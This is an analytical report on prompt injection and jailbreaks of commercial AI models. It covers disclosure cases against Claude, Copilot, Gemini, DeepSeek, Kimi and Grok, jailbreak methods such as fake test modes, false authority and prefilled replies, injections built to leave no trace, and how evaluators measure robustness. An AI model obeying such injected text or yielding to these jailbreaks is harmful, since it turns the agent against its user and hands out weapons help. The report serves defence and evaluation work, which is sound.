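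Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reports that Anthropic said the flaw "falls outside our current threat model". Anthropic argued that users choose which extensions to install and what permissions to give them. A spokesperson added that the attack works only on someone who has installed these tools and let them run without asking permission, and recommended the same caution as with any third-party software. Roy Paz of LayerX replied that assistants need deep access to be useful, but that their makers disclaim responsibility when somebody abuses that access. He wanted it to be clear who is responsible for each layer of security.

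The score of 10 out of 10 looks too high, because the attack works only if the victim has a particular combination of extensions, has turned off permission requests, and gives Claude a vague instruction at the right moment.

Anthropic's argument about permission doesn't settle the matter, because a user who lets Claude read a calendar and run code has not agreed to let anyone who can send an invitation choose the code. LayerX argued that Claude should get explicit consent at least once before it passes calendar data to a tool this powerful. That would have interrupted some legitimate automation, but this seems a small inconvenience compared with leaving strangers such a direct route to the user's computer. The flaw was apparently still unfixed when LayerX published its report in February 2026.

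### Where the security-boundary test breaks down

All these decisions are based on a test from ordinary software security. A flaw counts as a vulnerability if an attacker can use it to cross a security boundary and harm someone else. A security boundary separates what someone may see or do from what they may not, such as the one between two customers' accounts.

The test works well for Russell's reports and for Reprompt. It is more precise than a rule that separates direct from indirect injection. In one scenario from the 2025 competition, a user talked an AI medical assistant into disclosing another patient's records. The injection was direct, but it had a victim and crossed an obvious boundary.

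Checking whether somebody got past a permission works less well for an agent that reads untrusted text, because the attacker may not need to break any access rule. In LayerX's demonstration, Claude was allowed to read the calendar and the extension was allowed to run code. The breach happened when Claude treated a stranger's text as part of its user's request, so a company that checks only for broken access rules can conclude that nothing went wrong.

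The test can also miss harm that involves no stolen data. Microsoft found 31 companies putting hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. When a user clicks, the instructions tell the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. A user who later asks for medical or financial advice might get a biased answer without knowing why. In the Gemini case, the attacker also wanted to change what the assistant told its user.

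For agents, it is more useful to ask whether an outsider's content made the agent do something its user would object to. The table shows the answer for each of the four reports.

| Report | Possible victim | Did outside content steer the agent against its user? | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible text in Gemini | The user who gets false details | Yes | Declined to fix |
| Russell's Copilot findings | None shown | Mostly no | Closed |
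| Reprompt in Copilot | The user whose data leaks | Yes | Patched |
| Calendar event in Claude | The user whose computer runs the code | Yes | Declined to fix |

Companies have a reason to resist this broader question. Judging by the competitions, the answer will be yes for every agent on the market if attackers try for long enough, so a company that accepted all such reports would have a permanent list of flaws it couldn't completely fix. But closing a report as "not a vulnerability" implies that users have nothing to avoid. The company could instead accept the report as valid and say that it has no fix yet, so that users would at least know which combinations of tools to avoid.

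### Living with injection

In a December 2025 post about protecting its Atlas browser, OpenAI conceded that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and compared it to scams. Researchers outside the companies agree that no solution exists yet. Ariel Fogel of OWASP called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in the design of generative AI (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Developers therefore try to make attacks rarer and less damaging.

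The most dependable measure is to limit what an agent can do. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a combination of three abilities: seeing private data, reading text from strangers and sending information out. An agent that lacks any one of them can't be used to steal data in this way. But an assistant that answers email needs all three, so removing one makes it less useful.

Another measure is to have the user confirm risky actions, but people get tired of confirming and may approve requests without reading them. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code on most plans, so a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure, including in a study with 1,053 paid testers. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session,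 Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If Anthropic's results are right, they also weaken its earlier reply to LayerX, because they suggest that users are not very good at judging which actions to permit.

Users also cannot count on noticing an attack afterwards. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) describes injections designed to leave no trace in the agent's final answer. They stay hidden only if the agent returns to the user's original task after carrying out the attacker's. The user then gets the summary they asked for and has no obvious reason to look further.

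Developers also attack their own agents continuously and train them on the attacks that succeed. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an automated attacker for its Atlas browser, then retrained the browser's agent on the attacks it found. However, Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more injections left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large set of injections may be one attack repeated many times.

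### Zero successes in 720 attempts

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test it. According to the result Willison quotes, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger then attacked auto mode himself. He built a website and asked Claude Code to summarize it. The site contained no instructions to do anything harmful, but he arranged it so that Claude's own attempts to read it ended with Claude running his code. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, puts his success rate at roughly 60 to 80 per cent on a small sample. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, recounts that in a few runs Claude noticed the problem and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked its command.

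Both results can be correct. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, so the 720 attempts covered only 72 distinct scenarios. If those were a random sample of all possible attacks, zero successes would still be compatible with a true failure rate of about 4 per cent. They were not a random sample, and Rehberger designed his attack for this particular target. Willison later accepted a reader's point that the attack wasn't a classic prompt injection, because Claude never obeyed an instruction from the website. The distinction probably matters little to a user whose computer has run a stranger's code, but it matters for defence because a classifier trained to spot malicious instructions would have found none.

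Rehberger and Willison both recommend running coding agents in a sandbox with restricted internet access and no passwords or keys within reach. Prompt injection may still succeed there, but the attacker gains much less from it.

### How robust agents are now

The newest broad comparison comes from PromptArmor, which sells AI security and so benefits if agents look vulnerable. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* hides attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a portfolio of bonds, and checks whether the attacker achieves something serious, such as stealing data or installing ransomware. These are some of its results from November 2026:

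| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The margins of error overlap too much to rank the top four with confidence. The improvement within model families is much clearer. Attacks succeeded less than a quarter as often on Astra as on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released about two months earlier. The success rate fell by almost two-thirds from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.7.

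Even the low success rates add up for someone who uses an agent every day. If an agent met one attack like these each week, and each attack had an independent 2.4 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding within a year would be about 72 per cent. At 7.6 per cent per attack, it would be about 98 per cent. Most people probably won't meet attacks this good so often, but an employee whose inbox is valuable to criminals might.

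The scores also depend on which attacks are used. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect injections. The benchmark's name suggests that it comes from the Gray Swan competition. If it does, Anthropic had already received the competition's successful attacks on its earlier models. PromptArmor built its attacks separately, and they succeeded one time in ten against the newer Fable 5.2.

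## Developers that left known jailbreaks in place

Google, Microsoft and Anthropic gave reasons when they declined to fix prompt injections. In three other cases, outsiders reported or published a jailbreak that defeated a model's safeguards almost completely, but the developer appears to have said nothing in public. Two of the developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, are Chinese companies that let anyone download their models. The third is SpaceXAI, which was still called xAI when it received the jailbreak report.

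### An old jailbreak and a new DeepSeek model

FAR.AI published a test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 11 May 2026. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, describe asking the model for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. It refused every direct request. They then tried three attacks, none of which took much skill:

| Attack | Success rate | Attacker's time |
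|---|---|---|
| A public jailbreak that pretends the model is in a test mode | 100% | 15 minutes |
| A false claim that the user has special authority | 99.6% | 45 minutes |
| A fake safety check written into the start of the model's reply | 99.6% | 150 minutes |

In each field, between 98 and 100 per cent of attacks succeeded. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

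The first attack reflects worst on DeepSeek because it was public before FAR.AI used it. Someone had shared it on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged on V4-Pro, so a regression test would have caught it in minutes.

Struppek and colleagues don't give the number of requests or explain how they judged an answer harmful, so the difference between 98 and 100 per cent means little. But even if a fifth of the answers counted as successes were useless to an attacker, the attacks would still have worked about four times out of five.

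FAR.AI's testers ran their attacks through DeepSeek's own hosted service, which DeepSeek can change at any time. DeepSeek could have blocked the public jailbreak there without changing the model, although, as the testers stress, nobody can patch copies of an open model after its release.

DeepSeek appears not to have replied, and the little evidence about later versions doesn't show whether it fixed anything. Fireworks AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro is Redefining Security Agent Economics* reports that the August version refused none of 840 tasks on the CyberGym benchmark. But Fireworks didn't use a jailbreak, and a model that accepts benchmark tasks may still refuse plainly criminal requests.

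In early 2025 the security firm Wallarm found a jailbreak that exposed the system prompt of DeepSeek's chatbot. SC Media reported that, according to Wallarm, DeepSeek had dealt with it. At about the same time, Dyos (2025) reported in *Researchers say they had a '100% attack success rate' on jailbreak attempts* that another team said all its attempts to jailbreak DeepSeek had succeeded.

In March 2025, CERT/CC told DeepSeek about a jailbreak that reportedly worked on eight companies' chatbots. DeepSeek replied three weeks later, calling the report a "traditional jailbreak attack" and promising to keep improving the model's protection, according to CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and X had sent no statement by the time CERT/CC last revised its note. But CERT/CC also wrote that various vendors had altered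 their services to prevent the jailbreak. A developer can therefore fix a jailbreak without answering the person who reported it, a possibility that also matters in the three later cases.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro did no better against a similar attack six months later. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model gave harmful help on 0.3 per cent of direct requests about chemical, biological and cyber attacks. When they wrote the opening of the model's answer themselves, using the same short text every time, the figure rose to a maximum of 99.4 per cent. The attack worked in every field they tested.

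The method closely resembles the third attack on DeepSeek, which FAR.AI had described publicly in May. Moonshot therefore had five months to try that attack on its own model before K3.1 Pro's launch.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced that the model was available immediately on the company's own services and that its weights would follow by 4 November. FAR.AI published on 9 November. If Moonshot kept to its schedule, a fix made in response could protect the hosted version but not the copies people had already downloaded. By early December, Moonshot appeared to have neither replied nor announced a fix.

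Moonshot had already been warned about its safeguards by a joint CAISI and AISI evaluation of its previous model, Kimi K3, which found that they allowed help with developing exploits. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 also assisted with offensive hacking operations without any pushback. It was much less capable than the best American models, completing an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated network attack, while they completed 28.5.

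### The email to xAI

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to the address xAI provides for reporting jailbreaks. He included screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given clear, step-by-step guidance on building a highly destructive chemical weapon. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, he received only an automated response.

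This is one researcher's account of one email. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't name the model or give a success rate, and xAI may have fixed the jailbreak without telling Barton-Cooper. But he couldn't tell whether to write again, warn somebody else or assume the problem was gone. Grok's safeguards were still weak nine months later, when FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* put Grok 4.5 among the cheapest models to break.

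In *Dark LLMs*, Fire, Elbazis and colleagues (2025) developed a jailbreak that had been on Reddit for more than seven months into one that worked on nearly every model they tried. They contacted several leading companies through official channels, including bug bounties. Several didn't respond, and others told them that jailbreaks were out of scope. Fire and colleagues don't say which companies responded in which way, so readers can't use their account to compare developers.

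FAR.AI has had more success with companies it works with. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, its own progress report, reports that its red-teaming of GPT-5 and a benchmark it disclosed led OpenAI and Google to make fixes. OpenAI had worked with FAR.AI on the GPT-5 test, and working with a company is a much easier way to get its attention than sending an unsolicited email.

### Why a downloaded model is harder to fix

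Refusal training changes a model's weights, so every downloaded copy includes it. Classifiers, monitoring and account bans run on the developer's servers, and someone who downloads the model leaves them behind. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, tested K3 both on Moonshot's service, where a filter was active, and at another company that ran the official weights without one. (Agarwal also turned off the model's reasoning in the second set-up, so a difference between the two wouldn't show how much the filter helps.)

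People who run their own copy of a model also control everything it reads, including the start of its own reply. A hosted service can stop its users from writing that opening, as FAR.AI did, but nobody can stop someone who has the weights from doing so. That person can also remove the model's refusals, so that it no longer needs jailbreaking. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article in West Point's *CTC Sentinel*, examines how terrorists might use these "abliterated" models.

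Fixing jailbreaks in very large open models can still be useful, because most people will use these models through a company's servers, where the company can add classifiers. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits each, the format of the official files that Agarwal tested, they take up about 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory.

A fix on Moonshot's service would protect the public only from people using that service, and other hosts would each have to add their own fix. A criminal group that can afford to rent suitable hardware could run the model itself and avoid all of these fixes. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) makes the general point that a developer loses much of its power to restrict access, monitor use and update safeguards once a model's files have spread. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't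 delete the copies of the old one that others already have.

### What a developer could do before release

The easiest precaution is to try every public jailbreak of the previous model on the new one. FAR.AI needed 15 minutes to do this with DeepSeek. If any of them work, the developer has a good reason to postpone publishing the weights.

A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data, so that there is less for a jailbreak to unlock. Moonshot found that K3.1 Pro's skill at exploiting software came partly from security content in its general training data and partly from security tasks in its reinforcement learning, and cut both. To measure the effect, the company gave the model the source code of programs such as the Linux kernel, with a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and allowed it three attempts to take control of the program (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1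 Pro*). A version trained without the cuts succeeded on 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released version succeeded on 81.0 per cent.

Moonshot's cuts to the new model's hacking skills doubled its failure rate, but it was still nearly two and a half times as successful as K3, the model it replaced. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, notes that K3 had succeeded only 33.3 per cent of the time. The cuts covered only hacking, while FAR.AI's attack also drew out help with chemical and biological attacks.

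Moonshot argues that K3.1 Pro doesn't extend the frontier of hacking ability, because it is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It also says that open models let more organizations check their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. Both arguments have some force, but the first doesn't account for the closed models' safeguards. Criminals who can't get past the classifiers on a stronger closed model gain a lot from a slightly weaker model that they can jailbreak with a few lines of text.

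Moonshot released the hosted version of K3.1 Pro 12 days before the deadline for the weights, which created a good opportunity for outside testing, perhaps unintentionally. FAR.AI spent a total of three and a half hours on its three DeepSeek attacks, so 12 days would have been plenty of time for testers to attack K3.1 Pro and for Moonshot to retrain it against the simplest jailbreaks. Such a gap helps only if the developer invites testers and is willing to miss its release date.

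Fire and colleagues suggest two further measures. One is a separate filter, such as Meta's Llama Guard, that businesses can run alongside a model. It helps an honest company building a product, but an attacker can leave it switched off. The other is machine unlearning, which makes a trained model forget particular material. They say this would be useful "if perfected".

### Explanations for the silence

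A lack of reporting channels does little to explain these three cases. SpaceXAI had an address for this kind of report, and DeepSeek had answered CERT/CC the year before. FAR.AI's findings were also public, so DeepSeek and Moonshot could have responded without receiving a report.

Small safety teams and other priorities are more likely reasons, at least at SpaceXAI. A former employee told The Verge, as quoted in The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, "There is zero safety whatsoever in the company." The same source said that Elon Musk regarded safety measures as censorship. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) covers a lawsuit by the engineer Devin Kim, who says xAI dismissed him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety problems to its leaders. Barton-Cooper sent his email the next month.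 These accusations come from people who left on bad terms, but they fit with a finding based on company documents. Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that the company had released a model in violation of a safety policy it had published only that August.

There is less evidence about DeepSeek and Moonshot, but both have a commercial reason to avoid strict safeguards, since some customers dislike refusals. Fireworks, which sells access to V4-Pro, advertised the model's zero refusals in the first line of its summary.

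The fear of creating evidence for a lawsuit, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect makes companies reluctant to take reports, may also play a part. But ignoring an email is a poor way to avoid leaving a record. The sender keeps a copy, and the automated reply shows that it arrived. Doing nothing can also become part of the case against the company. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reports that the state accuses Musk and his companies of ignoring staff warnings before Grok made sexual images of real children. (The suit concerns image generation, not jailbreak reports.)

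The explanation is more plausible for what happens after the email arrives. If an engineer reproduces a jailbreak and writes a memo confirming that the model helps people build chemical weapons, the memo could hurt the company far more in court than an unread message from a stranger. A company worried about that might publish an address and then avoid investigating the reports sent to it. But there is no direct evidence that SpaceXAI reasoned this way, and the two Chinese companies are probably less worried about American negligence law.

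### A working jailbreak and nobody to tell

A researcher who gets no answer can take the jailbreak to CERT/CC, which contacts the companies. In 2025 it gave most of them seven weeks before it published its note, but gave X only 17 days. The researcher could also try a third-party bounty program such as 0DIN, whose *Program Scope* lists $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's guardrails, a small fraction of what OpenAI pays for a universal biological jailbreak. A third option is to go to AISI or CAISI, which a developer may find harder to ignore.

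FAR.AI's policy is to tell developers about flaws they can patch, and to share unpatched or unpatchable flaws with the wider community. Its DeepSeek post described the attacks without printing their text. The post warned businesses that use the model, but it also told criminals that a working jailbreak was already on social media.

Some researchers keep the jailbreaks they find secret. In July 2026 Pliny the Liberator, a jailbreaker who had taken part in Anthropic's public demo, said he was withholding a jailbreak that worked across different models. Nobody can check his claim while the method stays secret. If it was true, his decision kept the jailbreak from criminals, but it also kept any developer he hadn't told privately from blocking it. Somebody else might still find it.

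If a jailbreak also works on an open model, publishing it in full won't be safe however long the researcher waits, because downloaded copies will stay vulnerable even after every hosted service has blocked it. The researcher could instead keep the method private and publish only a general account, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose for the bounties, and also warn the other companies that host the affected models. Naming the companies that had fixed the jailbreak would put some pressure on one that hadn't answered, but it would also help attackers choose which models to try first.

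## How evaluators changed their tests when every system failed

In May 2024 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, reported that simple attacks had broken all five models it tested. By February 2026 it had jailbroken every model it had ever tested. Because every model fails, a hospital choosing between two chatbots can't tell from the results which one is harder to abuse, and a developer can't tell whether a year's work on its classifiers achieved anything. Evaluators have therefore started to measure how many hours, attempts or dollars they need to jailbreak a model.

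### Hours to a universal jailbreak

AISI times its own experts. These are the main comparisons from the UK AI Security Institute's trends report and from Davies' talk:

| Comparison | Quicker to break | Slower to break | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two leading models, six months apart, on biology | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
| Recent models from different developers, on biology | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours | About 10 |
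| One model, on different topics | About 10 minutes (other harms) | About 5 hours (biology) | About 30 |

The tester in the ten-minute case used an already public jailbreak, while the tester in the seven-hour case had to invent a new one. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

AISI doesn't name the two models in the first row or say whether the same company made them. Recent models from different developers can differ tenfold, so part of the 40-fold gap may be due to a difference between companies rather than progress over six months.

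Luck can also distort these figures, because AISI seems to have timed only one successful search per model. Suppose an expert has the same chance of jailbreaking either of two equally strong systems in every minute of searching. Jailbreaking the second will still take at least ten times as long as jailbreaking the first about one time in 11. It will take at least 40 times as long only about one time in 41, so luck alone probably doesn't explain the first row. Davies calls time to jailbreak a "pretty rough metric".

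The third row shows that progress has been narrow. Even within one category of misuse, AISI found malicious requests that a model answered without a jailbreak.

Models' scores on a science test accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in their robustness in the 2025 agent competition that AISI sponsored with Gray Swan. AISI concludes that a developer's spending and effort on defences matter much more. A smarter model can be easier to attack if it can read a language or code that the weaker model monitoring it cannot.

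AISI argues that it matters whether a system takes ten minutes or seven hours to break, even if every system breaks eventually. Its reason is that strong safeguards on the best models delay the day when a dangerous ability becomes easy to get and common. Defenders can use the delay to repair software or prepare for biological threats.

### FAR.AI's price list

FAR.AI, which had tested DeepSeek's model in May, published a ranking in July 2026 that gives the dollar cost of breaking each model. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, that can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

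The evaluators had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking. To save money, they first tried each attack on eight requests per field. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it again worked on at least half, they tried it on the full 72. They called an attack universal if it then worked on at least three quarters of the requests in any one field.

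| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. Timm and colleagues compared their automated graders with human judgements and found that the graders missed 24 per cent of real successes and wrongly counted 2 per cent of failures as successes. The graders checked whether an answer was specific and relevant but not whether it was correct, so some answers may have been useless to an attacker.

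Biology was again the best-defended field. The random search found no universal biological jailbreak for any of the four models. The expert's attacks had included ten such jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3, but none worked on Grok 4.5. In the other fields, Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI told general readers that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that drew out harmful information in every field. This seems to overstate the result, since $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one field.

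### How far to trust the dollars

The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, one can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 would succeed, so an attacker would need more than 300 attempts on average. FAR.AI converted that number of attempts into dollars. The limit therefore depends on the size of the test as well as the strength of the safeguards. If 10,000 attacks had all failed, the limit would have been about ten times higher for the same models. It is identical for Fable 5 and Sol, so it doesn't show which is stronger.

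The lower prices depend on the method of calculation. For hacking help from Grok 4.5, FAR.AI's announcement gives $24, which is evidently the total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The technical report also estimates what a single attacker would spend to find one jailbreak and confirm that it is reliable: $206 if the attacker screens out weak attacks first, and $954 if the attacker tests every attack in full. Hacking help is the cheapest kind to get from Grok by the first method, but it costs more than chemical, radiological or explosives help by the second.

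The models ranked in the same order under every method and setting that Timm and colleagues tried. That makes the ranking much more trustworthy than the prices. They acknowledge that the prices assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools.

### A test that some models pass

Alongside the ranking, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if no known or easily discovered version of the listed attacks can reliably get usable help with hacking or mass-casualty weapons. FAR.AI suggests that governments could make meeting the standard a requirement for the AI systems they buy.

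FAR.AI returned to pass or fail, but with a bar low enough that some models clear it. AISI's experts look for any attack that works and always seem to find one. FAR.AI tests only whether a model resists a fixed set of attacks that other companies already know how to stop, and two of the four models it tested did. Failing this test is more damning than failing AISI's, because the developer can't reply that every model fails. Passing it means less than passing AISI's would, and FAR.AI calls its leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

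Before publication, FAR.AI sent the full report to frontier companies so they could correct errors and improve their defences. None of the four ranked developers appears to have replied publicly.

### Why the same model has different prices

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in 1,500 attacks, whereas AISI often needed only hours to develop one for GPT-5.6 before its release. At $200 an hour, five hours of an expert's time costs $1,000, far less than $14,000.

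OpenAI's last repairs and AISI's inside access may each explain some of this, but the two groups also attacked differently. AISI's testers could learn from each failure and adjust. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to their target because running them thousands of times would have cost too much, although they note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the strongest systems. Their $14,000 limit is the price of one method, and a real attacker could choose a cheaper one.

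The cost of an attack also depends on the attacker's skill. On Grok 4.5, 77 per cent of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one field, compared with 6 per cent of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46 and 2 per cent. An experienced attacker could therefore expect to pay a small fraction of the published cost of attacking either model.

A new attack method can also make an old measurement obsolete. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes an automated attack, announced in February 2026, that found universal jailbreaks for biological questions against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5, for about $330 and $210 respectively. AISI told both companies before publication, and both developed specific countermeasures and kept working with AISI on their defences.

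The 3,700 hours of attacks in Anthropic's public demo would have been a very poor estimate of the effort needed to break its classifiers a year later.

But the $330 doesn't include developing the method, which took AISI months. Even with AISI's help, a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it. Only someone who already has the method can produce a jailbreak that cheaply, which is a good reason for AISI to keep the details to itself.

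The attack on Anthropic's classifiers also took 660,000 queries. AISI attacked OpenAI's classifiers from accounts that the company had agreed not to ban, and AISI expects that ordinary accounts would likely have been banned. Suppose that half of the 660,000 queries were flagged and that a developer banned each account after 100 flags. The attacker would need 3,300 accounts, which would probably be harder to get than $330. AISI recommends that developers look for suspicious patterns across many queries, because a classifier that judges each exchange separately will have trouble stopping this kind of attack.

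### Testing without the developers' help

In spring 2026, staff at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested AI systems more as a criminal would, by covertly asking ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help planning a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. The GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that all four produced feasible plans, each in less than 12 hours. The requests set off safeguards on every platform, including refusals, deleted answers or suspended accounts, but the staff got past them with common techniques.

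This is useful evidence about account bans, which AISI's tests often leave out. At least in these cases, the companies' enforcement didn't stop a determined user within half a day. The result is compatible with FAR.AI's high marks for Claude and ChatGPT, because the GAO tested earlier versions and needed only one plan from each platform. Getting one plan doesn't require a universal jailbreak. The information in the plans wasn't new, according to the GAO, but the platforms did in hours what might otherwise have taken weeks or months to put together.

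### Newer rankings

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the broadest recent comparison, measures the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. By early December 2026 it covered 54 models on chemical and biological weapons. Against GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.4 per cent of chemical attempts and 2.9 per cent of biological ones succeeded. Against Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the rates were 5.7 and 6.2 per cent. At those rates, an attacker would need an average of about 71 attempts to get one chemical answer from Astra and about 18 attempts to get one from Neon. Both models' biological safeguards failed more often than their chemical ones, so biology isn't always the best-defended field.

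Counting attempts avoids guesswork about an attacker's wages and tools. But a success means only that the safeguards failed in one conversation, and a project that needs dozens of answers is much harder. The success rate also depends on who is trying. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts. About 2.8 per cent of the attempts succeeded, but only about a quarter of the participants succeeded even once.

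None of these measures penalizes a developer for blocking harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would score best. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) describes an index that tries to correct this. It combines how often a model refuses harmful requests, including under common attacks, with how often it answers harmless ones, and gives more weight to the refusals. The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, which makes it easier to agree on the right answer but leaves out many of the borderline requests where false positives are common.

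MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* proposes another measure, the "Resilience Gap", which compares a model's ordinary behaviour with its behaviour under attack. A model that answers harmful questions even when not under attack can have a very small gap, so the gap is misleading without the model's ordinary score.

### What evaluators leave out

AISI calls the models in its 40-fold comparison Model A and Model B, explaining that it wants to show general trends rather than compare developers. The GAO likewise labels its platforms A to D. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), the GAO assigned the letters at random, and company officials generally told the agency they would keep improving safety. Since outsiders cannot match a letter to a company, no company has had to answer in public for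 its own result.

Anonymity probably helps AISI get access to unreleased safeguards, because developers choose whether to share them and might refuse if they expected to come last in a published table. FAR.AI could name companies because it tested products that anyone can buy. The evaluators who know the most about a safeguard are therefore often the least free to name its developer. AISI did name Anthropic and OpenAI when it published its automated attack, but only after giving them time to respond.

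Leaving out the method is easier to defend. AISI withheld its attack strings, its code and some details of how the automated attack works. FAR.AI published a redacted report and offers the full one on request to governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in the training data for new models. These precautions make it harder for outsiders to check the results, though FAR.AI's arrangement lets qualified people try.

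The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) withheld one study entirely. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes a two-day exercise in October 2024, in which about 40 researchers attacked several systems at a security conference in Virginia. The targets included Meta's Llama model and a security product from Robust Intelligence. The researchers found 139 new ways around the safeguards, or about one per person every half-day. For example, Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when asked in certain languages other than English.

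People familiar with the matter told *WIRED* that officials held the report back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. A participant confirmed in a September 2025 blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that the group had written the report and that it had never come out, but only hinted at the reason. The change of government may not be the only reason, since a former NIST employee said that such studies had been very difficult to publish under President Biden too.

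Company representatives attended the exercise, so the developers of the tested systems probably learned about their flaws. The people who weren't there lost the most, including other developers, who could have checked their models for the same weaknesses, especially the one involving languages. Organizations that rely on NIST's risk framework would also have wanted to know that participants found some of its categories too vague to use.

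### What NIST's proof implies

NIST was much more open about a theoretical result. In June 2026 it announced Apostol Vassilev's proof that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. Vassilev built on the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that a consistent system with a finite number of rules can't settle every question in mathematics. Adding a rule to close one gap produces a larger system with another gap. Vassilev argues that the same is true of the rules that govern an AI model.

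If he is right, AISI's unbroken record of successes needs no special explanation, and a developer that claims its model can't be jailbroken is mistaken. (A guardrail that blocked every request would stop every attack, so the result matters only for systems that still have to answer harmless questions.)

Safeguards can be useful even if some attack will always defeat them, just as a combination lock is useful even though some combination opens it. The proof that such an attack exists doesn't tell attackers how to find it, and NIST stresses that developers can still make their systems hard to exploit. The proof therefore doesn't excuse weak safeguards like those of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which a public jailbreak defeated in 15 minutes. FAR.AI found that every weakness in its July tests involved a class of attack for which defences already existed.

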